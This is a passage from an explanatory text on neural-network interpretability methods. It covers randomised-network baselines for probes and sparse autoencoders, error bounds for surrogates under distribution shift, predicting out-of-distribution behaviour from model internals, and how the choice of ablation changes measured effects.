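**Sentiment in BERT.** The paper averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 IMDb sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict whether the sentiment was positive or negative. It used tenfold cross-validation, repeatedly training the probe on nine tenths of the data and testing it on the rest, so that each tenth was used once for testing. Probes at every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised BERTs.

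A likely reason is that even a random network gives each word its own fixed list of numbers, or embedding, at the input. Averaging over a sentence then produces a rough record of which words it contains, and words like "awful" reveal a lot about sentiment. Training may still have contributed something, since the trained BERT's advantage grew in the later layers and a larger sample might have made it significant.

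**Parts of speech in BERT.** The probes labelled individual words as nouns, verbs and so on, using 500 sentences from the standard CoNLL-2003 dataset. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as in earlier work. Only the middle layers did significantly better than a baseline of 100 randomised networks, and the effects were much smaller than against a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already available from the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the test measures only the trained network's improvement over the randomised ones.

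Testing each of BERT-base's 12 layers after the embeddings brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would require p ≤ 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042 to show that a particular layer outperforms the randomised networks. A test with 100 randomised networks cannot produce a p-value that low; at least 239 would be needed.

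**Place coordinates in Pythia-160m.** The last experiment revisits a claim by Gurnee and Tegmark that language models develop linear representations of space. It trains ridge regressions, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on the places' names. The score is R², the share of the variation in held-out places' coordinates that the regression accounts for. This time the 100 randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them were randomised.

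The raw embeddings gave an R² of about 0.45 before any layer had processed the names, and R² fell to about 0.38 after the randomised layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores. This figure measures how reliably the trained model outscores the random ones, not by how much. If the random networks' R² had a standard deviation of 0.004, for instance, 25 standard deviations would be an improvement of only 0.1.

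Most of what the probe could read was already in Pythia's embeddings. If the paper had compared the trained model only with random guessing, readers might have attributed all of the 0.45 to the layers. The embeddings are also learned in training, so the result does support the claim that the trained model contains geographical information, but the layers account for much less of that information than the 0.45 alone might have suggested.

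Randomising everything would have tested whether training made any difference at all, whereas keeping the embeddings tests what the later layers add. The paper lists other options, including partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. A rotation isn't a useful baseline for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same predictions. It helps test claims about individual neurons, because it mixes them together.

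### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of random counterpart: models with their original weights from before training, models with weights redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of the trained ones, and models with everything redrawn except the embeddings. As a control, they replaced each word's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise every time the word appeared, so that the activations carried no consistent information about the text.

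They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them. They scored each description by showing the model passages with highlighted words, only some of which activated the feature, and asking which passages had the right words highlighted. For Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The random networks did relatively worse at the smallest model sizes.

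The features themselves suggest why. In the random networks, they tended to respond to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". A feature like this is easy to describe accurately, and it needs no learned computation beyond keeping different words apart. Heap and colleagues measured the difference using entropy:

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on word t. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. (Strictly, the calculation uses tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.) In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it was generally lower and showed no such growth in complexity. Only the trained models had features that were spread over many words and still matched their descriptions.

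The usual scores did not detect a real difference between the networks, but a second descriptive measure did. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. They tested one family of models on one text dataset, and cite earlier work on chess-playing networks in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

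In a 2026 follow-up, Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstructed activations. They froze one or the other at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start. In the main comparison, on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for their feature descriptions, while ordinary ones scored 0.90. On a test of whether single features pick out concepts such as sentiment or language, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

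These comparisons are less damaging than they appear, because the version that came closest on descriptions wasn't very random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees. At that angle, a direction of length 1 has a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction, which training can set freely. The fully frozen versions were much worse at reconstructing activations, explaining about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary autoencoder. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features had descriptions scoring above 0.7.

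On the concept test, however, the best single feature scored 0.70 in one setting even with a completely random decoder. The ordinary autoencoder scored the same, and guessing would give 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance.

They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. The 71% correctly describes how well the autoencoders reconstruct these activations, but it doesn't show that they found the features that generated them.

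### Explanations as statistics of a function

Bordt and colleagues offer a general account of results like these, arguing that explanations are statistics that summarise a function, much as a mean or a median summarises a dataset. Formally, a statistic of a function is a rule F that takes a function f, a probability distribution 𝒟 and sometimes a particular input x, and returns a short list of numbers, F(f, 𝒟, x). Error rates, fairness measures and Shapley values fit this definition. Bordt and colleagues extend the idea to probes and sparse autoencoders, which summarise a dataset of activations.

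It is possible to calculate a statistic that answers no question anyone has. Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. They think many popular explanations fail this test. Methods for scoring how "important" each input feature is give very different answers, as the two kinds of Shapley value did in the previous section, so they can't all formalise the same concept. Benchmarks won't settle which is right, just as a competition couldn't settle whether the mean or the median better summarises incomes.

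This account fits the random-network results well. The probe's accuracy on a random BERT and the description score for a feature that responds to "papers" are both valid statistics, but it is a mistake to read them as measures of what the network learned. Bordt and colleagues compare this kind of error to the common misreading of a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

For some purposes, a descriptive statistic is enough. Suppose a hospital wants to share a network's activations with a contractor, and a probe can read each patient's sex from them. The contractor could read it too, so the privacy problem exists whether or not the network uses the information. The problem would remain even if a probe were equally accurate on a random network's activations, so the randomised-network test is irrelevant here.

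*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the statistical view for observational queries but objects that many claims in the field are interventional, such as "this component implements this step". Evaluating such claims requires a causal model. The objection applies if F depends only on the function from inputs to outputs. In the two-node network from the first section, making B copy A instead of X leaves that function unchanged, so any such statistic stays the same, even though forcing A to 0 now has a different effect.

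However, Bordt and colleagues' definition is broader than the word "descriptive" suggests. A footnote allows F to depend on the network's parameters when a method requires it, and the effect of an ablation would then count as a statistic too. Their account lacks a way to distinguish statistics that need an intervention from those that don't. Their demand that researchers state which question a statistic answers would expose many of the same mismatches if the question is precise enough.

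Other critics argue that an explanation must do more than summarize correlations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts an explanation as valid in that field only if it is causal and mechanistic, among other conditions. Its companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), gives the example of predicting above-average ice cream sales from a report of a shark attack. The prediction may be reliable, but it leaves out the hot weather or crowded beaches that could cause both.

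Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, complain that most mechanistic interpretability is "fundamentally descriptive", meaning that it studies what a finished model computes, not why training made it compute that. In this sense, even a circuit confirmed by ablation is descriptive. Comparing a trained network with its starting weights, as Heap and colleagues did, is a small step towards explaining why, because it shows what changed during training, though not what caused the change.

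### What a descriptive answer supports

These criticisms limit what we can infer from a well-measured descriptive result, but they don't make it false. For Pythia-160m, the evidence supports the claim that, on this set of place names, a linear regression predicts coordinates better from the final layers than from the output of randomised layers. Whether the same regression would work on other kinds of text is a question about new inputs. The result also leaves open whether the coordinates influence how Pythia completes a sentence about Paris, because the researchers read the activations without changing them.

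## Predicting what a model does on new inputs

Using the Pythia regression on other kinds of text would be an example of distribution shift, where researchers fit a surrogate on one kind of input and use it on another.

If the new inputs are available, running the network on them is the surest way to find out what it outputs. A surrogate is useful when nobody has the inputs yet, when running the network on all of them would cost too much, or when people want to reason about a whole class of inputs at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists prediction as one of the field's aims, alongside evaluation and control.

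### How much a surrogate's error can change

Let P be the distribution of the inputs on which researchers fitted a surrogate, and Q the distribution of the inputs on which they want to use it. Let d(x) be the surrogate's error on input x, on a scale from 0 (the same answer as the network) to 1 (as wrong as possible). The average error is Σ P(x)d(x) on the old inputs and Σ Q(x)d(x) on the new ones, so the change is

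𝔼_Q[d] − 𝔼_P[d] = Σ_x (Q(x) − P(x)) × d(x)

Errors on inputs that have become more common add to this sum, and errors on inputs that have become rarer subtract from it. The sum is therefore largest if the error is 1 on every input that has become more common and 0 on all the others. This gives

𝔼_Q[d] − 𝔼_P[d] ≤ Σ_{x: Q(x) > P(x)} (Q(x) − P(x))

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions, TV(P, Q). It is the amount of probability that has to move to turn P into Q, and it lies between 0 and 1. Both distributions sum to 1, so the probability that some inputs gain is exactly what the others lose. Swapping P and Q in the argument therefore gives the same limit on how far the error can fall:

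| 𝔼_Q[d] − 𝔼_P[d] | ≤ TV(P, Q)

We can't improve this bound without knowing more about the surrogate, because some surrogates reach it. In the two-node network from the first section, the undisturbed output equals the input X. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.05 when researchers fit a surrogate and with probability 0.9 when they use it. Only the input X=1 has become more common, so the total variation distance is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. The table compares three surrogates:

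| Surrogate | Error when P(X=1) = 0.05 | Error when P(X=1) = 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | +0.85 |
| Always 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.85 |
| Copy X | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Always 0" looks like a good explanation on the old inputs, where it is right 95% of the time, but it is right on only 10% of the new ones. The accuracy of "Always 1" rises by the same 85 percentage points. The distance is the same in all three rows because it depends only on the inputs, so we can't use it to predict which surrogate will stay accurate after the shift.

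For errors that range from 0 to a maximum M instead of 1, the bound is M × TV(P, Q). The surrogate x2 from the second section also reaches this bound. Its squared error can be as high as 4. When the features change from always equal to independent, half of the probability moves to inputs that never occurred before, so TV(P, Q) is 0.5. The bound is then 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is the average error of x2 on the new inputs.

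The bound is most useful for small shifts. If 3% of the probability moves, a surrogate with an error of 0.02 will have an error of at most 0.05 after the shift. But a set of English prompts and a set of French prompts have no prompts in common, so the distance between them is 1 and the bound places no limit on the error.

Two surrogates can match a model perfectly on the old inputs and disagree on all the new ones. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish after training on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron is active whenever the model outputs a masculine word. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the training data equally well, but only the first reading implies that the model infers gender from profession. Sentences about male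 nurses or female doctors would distinguish the two readings, but the training data contains none.

If we can sample the new inputs and run the network on some of them, we can measure the surrogate's error directly and don't need the bound. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, do something similar for explanations of expensive language models. Explaining 50 of GPT-4o's predictions with a standard method takes about 50,000 calls to the model and would cost over $100, so they generate the explanations from a cheaper model instead. Before using the cheaper model for a task, they compare both models' explanations on up to 50 of the task's inputs, and continue only if the cheaper model's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's. They also check each later input and skip it if the two models give different answers. This approach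 cut costs by 88%, but the comparison has to be repeated for each new task because passing it on one task doesn't validate the cheaper model for others.

### Simplified transformers that stop matching the original

An early test gave discouraging results for the idea that a surrogate made from the network's own parts would be safer than one fitted to its outputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to continue strings of correctly nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket and were at most 10 levels deep. To close a bracket properly, a model has to find the most recent one still open, which may be many positions back.

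A transformer finds it by attention. Each position in the string has two lists of numbers, one describing what the position is looking for and the other what it has to offer. The model compares these lists and draws most heavily on the positions that match best. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in the second of the model's two layers in three ways:

- They found the few directions along which the lists varied most and discarded the rest, using singular value decomposition.
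- They sorted the lists into clusters and replaced each list with the centre of its cluster.
- They made every position attend only to its single best match.

The first two simplifications are based on 1,000 training strings, while the third needs no data. Each produces a proxy model that can run on any input, so its predictions can be compared directly with the original model's.

A proxy with only four directions agreed with the original model almost 100% of the time on unfamiliar strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. The original was still almost perfect on new patterns, but the proxy often disagreed with it, so a researcher who trusted the proxy would have underestimated how well the model generalises. The same was true of strings nested more deeply than any in training. The original was correct on about 75% of these, and a proxy with eight directions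 failed on some strings of depth 11 and 12 that the original got right.

A small example, not from the paper, shows how a simplification can be exact on old inputs and wrong on new ones. Suppose a network stores h = (10·x1, x2) and outputs the second number. On the old inputs, x1 and x2 are both 1 or both −1, so h is always (10, 1) or (−10, −1). These points lie on one line through the origin, so a proxy that keeps only that direction loses nothing. On a new input with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the network stores (10, −1) and outputs −1. The proxy replaces (10, −1) with the nearest point on the line, about (9.8, 0.98), and outputs 0.98. The proxy gets the sign wrong because the nearest point depends mostly on the first stored number, which is much larger than the second.

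Friedman and colleagues explain their results similarly. The simplified lists kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was usually enough for familiar strings. Fitting the simplification on more varied inputs might help, but they note that the method would still discard any feature that accounts for little of the variation, and such a feature can matter for generalisation.

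The best-match proxy made the opposite error. It was faithful on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original model. At those depths the original sometimes attended most to the right bracket but also gave some weight to the wrong ones, and the simplification removed that extra weight. So we can't correct for the problem by assuming that a model always generalises better than its proxy.

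They found the same problem in somewhat larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time (one of several attention mechanisms that work side by side in a layer) by reducing its number of directions. The original and the proxy then agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The drop was greatest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. For one head, agreement on repeated names was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on other languages. Agreement did not clearly drop on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues about which bracket comes next.

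The experiments used small models and simplified one component at a time, so the gaps could be larger or smaller in a modern language model. But the results show that agreement on familiar inputs, even close to 100%, is weak evidence of agreement on unfamiliar ones.

### Attention patterns that predict which rule a model learned

Friedman and colleagues asked whether a simplified copy of one network continues to match it on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks that behaved alike on familiar inputs, then tried to predict from each network's internals how it would behave on unfamiliar ones.

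Their main task was to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Two rules give the right labels throughout training:

- **Equal count:** the string has as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
- **Nested:** the counts are equal and, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The test strings had equal counts but wrong nesting, as in "())(", so a model that follows the equal-count rule labels them true and a model that follows the nested rule labels them false. No test string could have appeared in training, so the total variation distance between the training and test distributions is 1, and a model's accuracy on familiar strings does not limit how it can behave on the test strings.

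Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the random seeds and the weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the test strings, 66 models followed the equal-count rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nested rule at least 90% of the time. Many fell in between, especially among the three-layer models.

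Another 18 models followed neither rule and labelled a test string true if it began with an opening parenthesis and false otherwise. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled many of them. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Someone fitting a surrogate to the models' behaviour on familiar strings would have had no reason to include it.

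To predict which rule a model had learned, Li and colleagues looked at the attention from the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. They called a position a violation if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to that point. In "())(", the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more attention than every other position, or if it gives every violation less. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

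Models with at least one hierarchical head usually followed the nested rule. Li and colleagues counted a model as nested if its answers matched that rule on more than half of the test strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head were nested, and 68% of the nested models had such a head. Finding a hierarchical head is therefore good evidence that a model follows the nested rule, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

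They also tested these predictions on models that weren't used to fit the predictor. The scores below are AUC-ROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen nested model above a randomly chosen non-nested one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Information used | Randomly chosen new models | Models from a new training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
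| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The middle column shows why baselines matter. The details of how Li and colleagues trained each model predicted its rule better than its internals did. The internals were more useful for a combination of layers and weight decay that was missing from the predictor's data, where the training details were almost no help.

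The attention statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical heads in both columns. These statistics, such as how much attention fell near the end of the string, took no account of violations. So the familiar activations contain a signal about the rule, but we don't need the concept of a hierarchical head to detect it.

A second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. On the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main auxiliary. For example, both rules turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" The two rules gave different results on the test sentences. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main auxiliary produces the correct question,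 "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

This time the signal was an early head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, and 59 of the 79 models had it. Li and colleagues report that 76% of these 59 models used the correct rule more often than not in the new sentences, and that 85% of all the models using the correct rule had the head. From these figures, we can infer that 45 of the 59 models with the head used the correct rule, as did 8 of the 20 without it. Predicting a model's rule from whether it had the head would be right for 57 models (72%), only slightly better than predicting the correct rule for every model, which would be right for 53 (67%).

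### Predictive heads that work against the rule

Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads predict the nested rule because they carry it out. They made every head in a parenthesis model attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any pattern in the attention and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The effect of the ablation depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. In models with them, the ablation made nested behaviour less common, as we would expect if the heads helped to apply the rule. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string's last position is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. In models with these heads, the ablation made nested behaviour more common, so the heads interfered with the nested rule even though their presence was a sign of it. Two other methods,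 ablating one head at a time and replacing its attention with an average pattern, gave the same result.

This result applies to heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on the new strings. About a quarter of the heads classified as sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones. When they classified heads on familiar strings, as they had for their predictions, ablating either type tended to make nested behaviour less common. The experiments therefore show that a head can predict a rule and counteract it, but not that the predictions from familiar strings mostly relied on such heads.

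In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. These heads predicted the rule, to the limited extent described above, even though the models could apply it without them. Li and colleagues present the reversal in the parenthesis models as proof that such cases exist, but don't claim that it is general.

They suggest that the sign-matching heads may be side effects of learning the nested rule, or may malfunction on new inputs. They rule out leftovers from early training, their explanation for the 18 models with a shortcut, because weight decay tends to remove such leftovers but made sign-matching heads more common.

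### Features that lie on the path to the answer

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, would answer a prompt correctly. They found that the features the model used to produce its answers were the most reliable predictors when the prompts' distribution shifted. This seems to contradict what Li and colleagues' results might suggest, that prediction doesn't require causal evidence.

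The researchers tested the model on five tasks: identifying who receives something in a sentence, judging whether a price falls within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction. For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that should not affect the right answer, such as adding typos, translating the prompt or replacing dollar signs with lira signs. The model made more mistakes on all ten sets of changed prompts than on the originals. Rewording the prompt in the task about who receives something lowered accuracy from 98% to 71%.

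Huang and colleagues' best method, counterfactual simulation, needs a simple algorithm for the task and the place in the network where each step happens. For the price task, the algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. They located these steps with interchange interventions, which copy part of one run's activations into another run. To assess whether the model answers a new prompt in lira correctly, they copy its activations for one step into several runs on dollar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model carried out that step properly in lira, the dollar runs should give the answers that the algorithm predicts. The more often this happens, the more likely the model's answer to the lira prompt is correct.

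Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in 8 of the 10 shifted settings, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't need examples of wrong answers, but it requires many extra runs of the model and prior knowledge of the task. When the researchers lengthened the prompts in the instruction-following task, the model's own confidence in its answer was a better predictor, scoring 0.93 against 0.86 for counterfactual simulation.

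Because counterfactual simulation differs from a probe in so many ways, its success doesn't isolate the value of choosing causal features. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of probe at different places in the network. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes to separate correct from incorrect answers, using activations either at the end of the prompt, a common choice, or at the places that carry the steps of the algorithm. Averaging the scores they report gives:

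| Basis for the prediction | Original prompts | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its first output tokens | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Probe on the steps of the algorithm | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The two probes perform almost equally well on the original prompts. Both do worse on the changed prompts, but the probe on the algorithm's steps leads by about 7 points. Most of this lead comes from the tasks about receiving something and recalling facts. The probes score almost the same on the multiple-choice and instruction-following tasks.

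A probe's accuracy on its original prompts can be a misleading guide to its accuracy on new ones. On the price task, the probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.96 with dollar signs and 0.63 with lira signs. On reworded prompts about who receives something, it scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing. On the price task, the probe on the algorithm's steps also fell from 0.96 to 0.69, while counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Probing the algorithm's steps helps, but a classifier trained on one kind of prompt can still have the wrong decision boundary for another.

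### How both results can hold

Li and colleagues studied different networks, using evidence from familiar strings to predict each network's overall behaviour on strings it had not yet processed. Huang and colleagues studied one network on different prompts, using its activations on each prompt to make a prediction about its answer to that prompt.

When networks vary, a side effect can be good evidence of which rule a network has learned. Suppose 50 of 100 networks learn the nested rule, and an attention head develops in 40 of these and in 2 of the others. Finding the head in a network raises the probability that it learned the nested rule from 50% to 40/42, or 95%. If the head does nothing, disabling it in every network would still leave 50 that follow the nested rule. Predicting the rule requires only the observational probability P(nested | head), whereas disabling the head measures its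 effect.

Side effects are less dependable when the inputs vary and the network stays the same. If the network miscalculates whether a price is above the lower limit, its answer will often be wrong, however the prompt is worded. An activation that merely tends to accompany correct answers doesn't affect the answer, so the correlation can disappear when the wording changes.

Even so, a causal role doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Huang and colleagues found activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but were poor at predicting whether it would be correct. They suggest that the network computes these early steps easily and gets them right whether or not it makes a mistake later, which would explain why the activations don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

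A feature may predict a model's behaviour without causing it, and a feature that does cause behaviour may not predict the model's errors. Huang and colleagues' evidence suggests that causal features are better predictors on average, in tasks whose algorithms are at least partly known. A particular non-causal feature could still predict well without contradicting that average.

Li's predictor is itself a surrogate vulnerable to distribution shift, but across networks instead of inputs. The score for hierarchical heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on networks from a new training setting, and a more radical change in training could break the link altogether. Measuring the link also took hundreds of networks whose behaviour on the new strings was already known, and a company with one large model has no comparable set. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may not hold for real models,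 and that any single attention head matters less in a larger network.

Huang's method uses interventions to predict whether the model will answer a lira prompt correctly in an undisturbed run. The circuit checks in the second section also use interventions to answer a question about an undisturbed run.

### Harder tests on larger models

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) presents a competition to make such predictions about models that solve olympiad-level mathematics problems. Entrants get a problem, a model that solves it and a type of alteration, such as different numbers. They must use the model's internals to predict whether it would still solve most of the altered versions. The organisers check the predictions by generating these versions from a template of each solution and running the model on them.

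The organisers' first attempts did only modestly well on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that used the model's uncertainty while solving the problem was right 69% of the time (±10 points). These methods were simple and the sample was small, so the competition may produce better methods. For now, the results suggest that it is difficult to tell from a correct solution to a hard problem whether the model would succeed on a variation.

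Lee and colleagues summarise earlier work on sparse autoencoders, including that of Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, as having mixed results. The autoencoders showed promise when training data was scarce or contained wrong labels, but often failed to help on new kinds of input. They could help because a probe that reads a few meaningful features has fewer accidental patterns to rely on than one that reads every activation. But researchers also fit the autoencoder itself to a particular set of texts, which can cause further failures. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

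They rate four families of methods on whether each yields testable predictions of this kind. Sparse autoencoders and probes get "maybe", and attention patterns get "no". Li's parenthesis models are a counterexample to the rating for attention patterns, at least for small networks trained on an artificial task.

Lee and colleagues propose using a model's internals to decide what to test. If a translation model's activations for gender and profession overlap, researchers could write sentences about female doctors and run the model on them before anyone has reported a mistake. They would use the surrogate only to predict where the model may fail, and would check those predictions against the model's actual translations. A poor surrogate would still waste some tests and miss some failures.

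## Predicting the effect of changing a model's internals

To fix a translation model's errors by changing its internals, an engineer has to predict how the model would behave if they changed one of its activations, which is an interventional query. Knowing where the model is likely to go wrong isn't enough to work out which change would prevent the errors.

### The steps of an interventional query

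We have to choose four things: a component A, a replacement value a′ for its activation, an input distribution P_U and an outcome Y, such as the probability of a certain answer. We then draw an input u, run the unaltered network on it and record Y(u). Next we run the network on the same input with A forced to a′ and record Y(u | do(A=a′)). The difference is the effect on that input, and the average effect is

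𝔼_{u∼P_U} [ Y(u | do(A=a′)) − Y(u) ]

A network can process the same input with and without the change, so we can measure these differences directly, and the uncertainty comes only from using a limited sample. A medical trial can't do this, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. If the replacement comes from another run, a′ is random too, and we also average over the possible replacements.

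In the two-node network from the first section, A and B both copy an input X that is 1 with probability 0.3, and Y is 1 if either of them is 1. To allow for fractional activations, we now define Y as the larger of A and B, which gives the same outputs as before when A and B are 0 or 1. Without any intervention, Y averages 0.3.

| Replacement for A | Average output | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
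| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A's mean, 0.3 | 0.51 | +0.21 |
| A's value in another random run | 0.51 | +0.21 |
| 1 | 1.00 | +0.70 |

With the mean, the output is 1 in 30% of runs and 0.3 in the rest, so it averages 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. With a value from another run, the output is 0 only if X is 0 in both runs, so it also averages 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

"The effect of A" is therefore incomplete until we name the replacement. It also depends on the input distribution, as the first section showed.

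### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Suppose an attention head outputs 11 on half the inputs and 9 on the other half, and the network adds this number to its final score. Zero ablation lowers the score by 10 on average. Mean ablation replaces both values with 10, which lowers half the scores by 1 and raises the other half by 1, for an average effect of 0. Resampled ablation, which uses the head's value from another run, also has an average effect of 0.

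The head still matters because it distinguishes the two halves of the inputs. Squaring each change in the score before averaging keeps increases and decreases from cancelling. The average squared change is 101 for zero ablation, 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resampled ablation. Outcomes such as accuracy also avoid the cancellation, because scrambling a useful signal usually lowers accuracy whether the score rises or falls.

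*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its mean and a variation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Later layers may rely on the mean, so removing it can do damage that has little to do with the information the head carries. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. It lists another option, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least harms the model's performance.

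Zero ablation is still appropriate for some questions. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it to find out what happens when a group of heads is turned off completely, which anyone planning to delete those heads also needs to know.

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of problems. Removing five random heads reduced performance by about 6%.

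The choice of replacement value matters far more when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit than when they ablate the circuit itself. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing the identified components gave results within seven percentage points of each other under zero, mean and resampled ablation. Keeping only those components and replacing all the others preserved the model's original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

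The paper explains that setting everything outside a circuit to zero makes the circuit look better than it is, because this also removes the components that lower the score of the word it predicts. For example, suppose a circuit adds 5 to the predicted word's score, other components add 3, and others subtract 6. The intact network gives the word a score of 2. Zeroing everything outside the circuit raises the score to 5, so the prediction easily survives, but the test doesn't show that the circuit can sustain the prediction when the opposing components are active.

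*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, found a similar mismatch. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters kept about 70% of its accuracy when the researchers set all heads outside a selected set to zero. Setting only the selected heads to zero lowered accuracy by less than 6%. The paper attributes such results to redundancy or to the removal of heads that interfere with the task.

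The replacement used in an ablation can also change which methods rank best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for ranking components by importance. Several gradient-based methods did well when the test replaced activations with those from other runs, but not nearly as well when it replaced them with zeros.

### Copying activations from another prompt

Activation patching takes its replacement from a chosen prompt instead of a random one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a standard version with three runs:

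1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but copy in one component's activation from the clean run.

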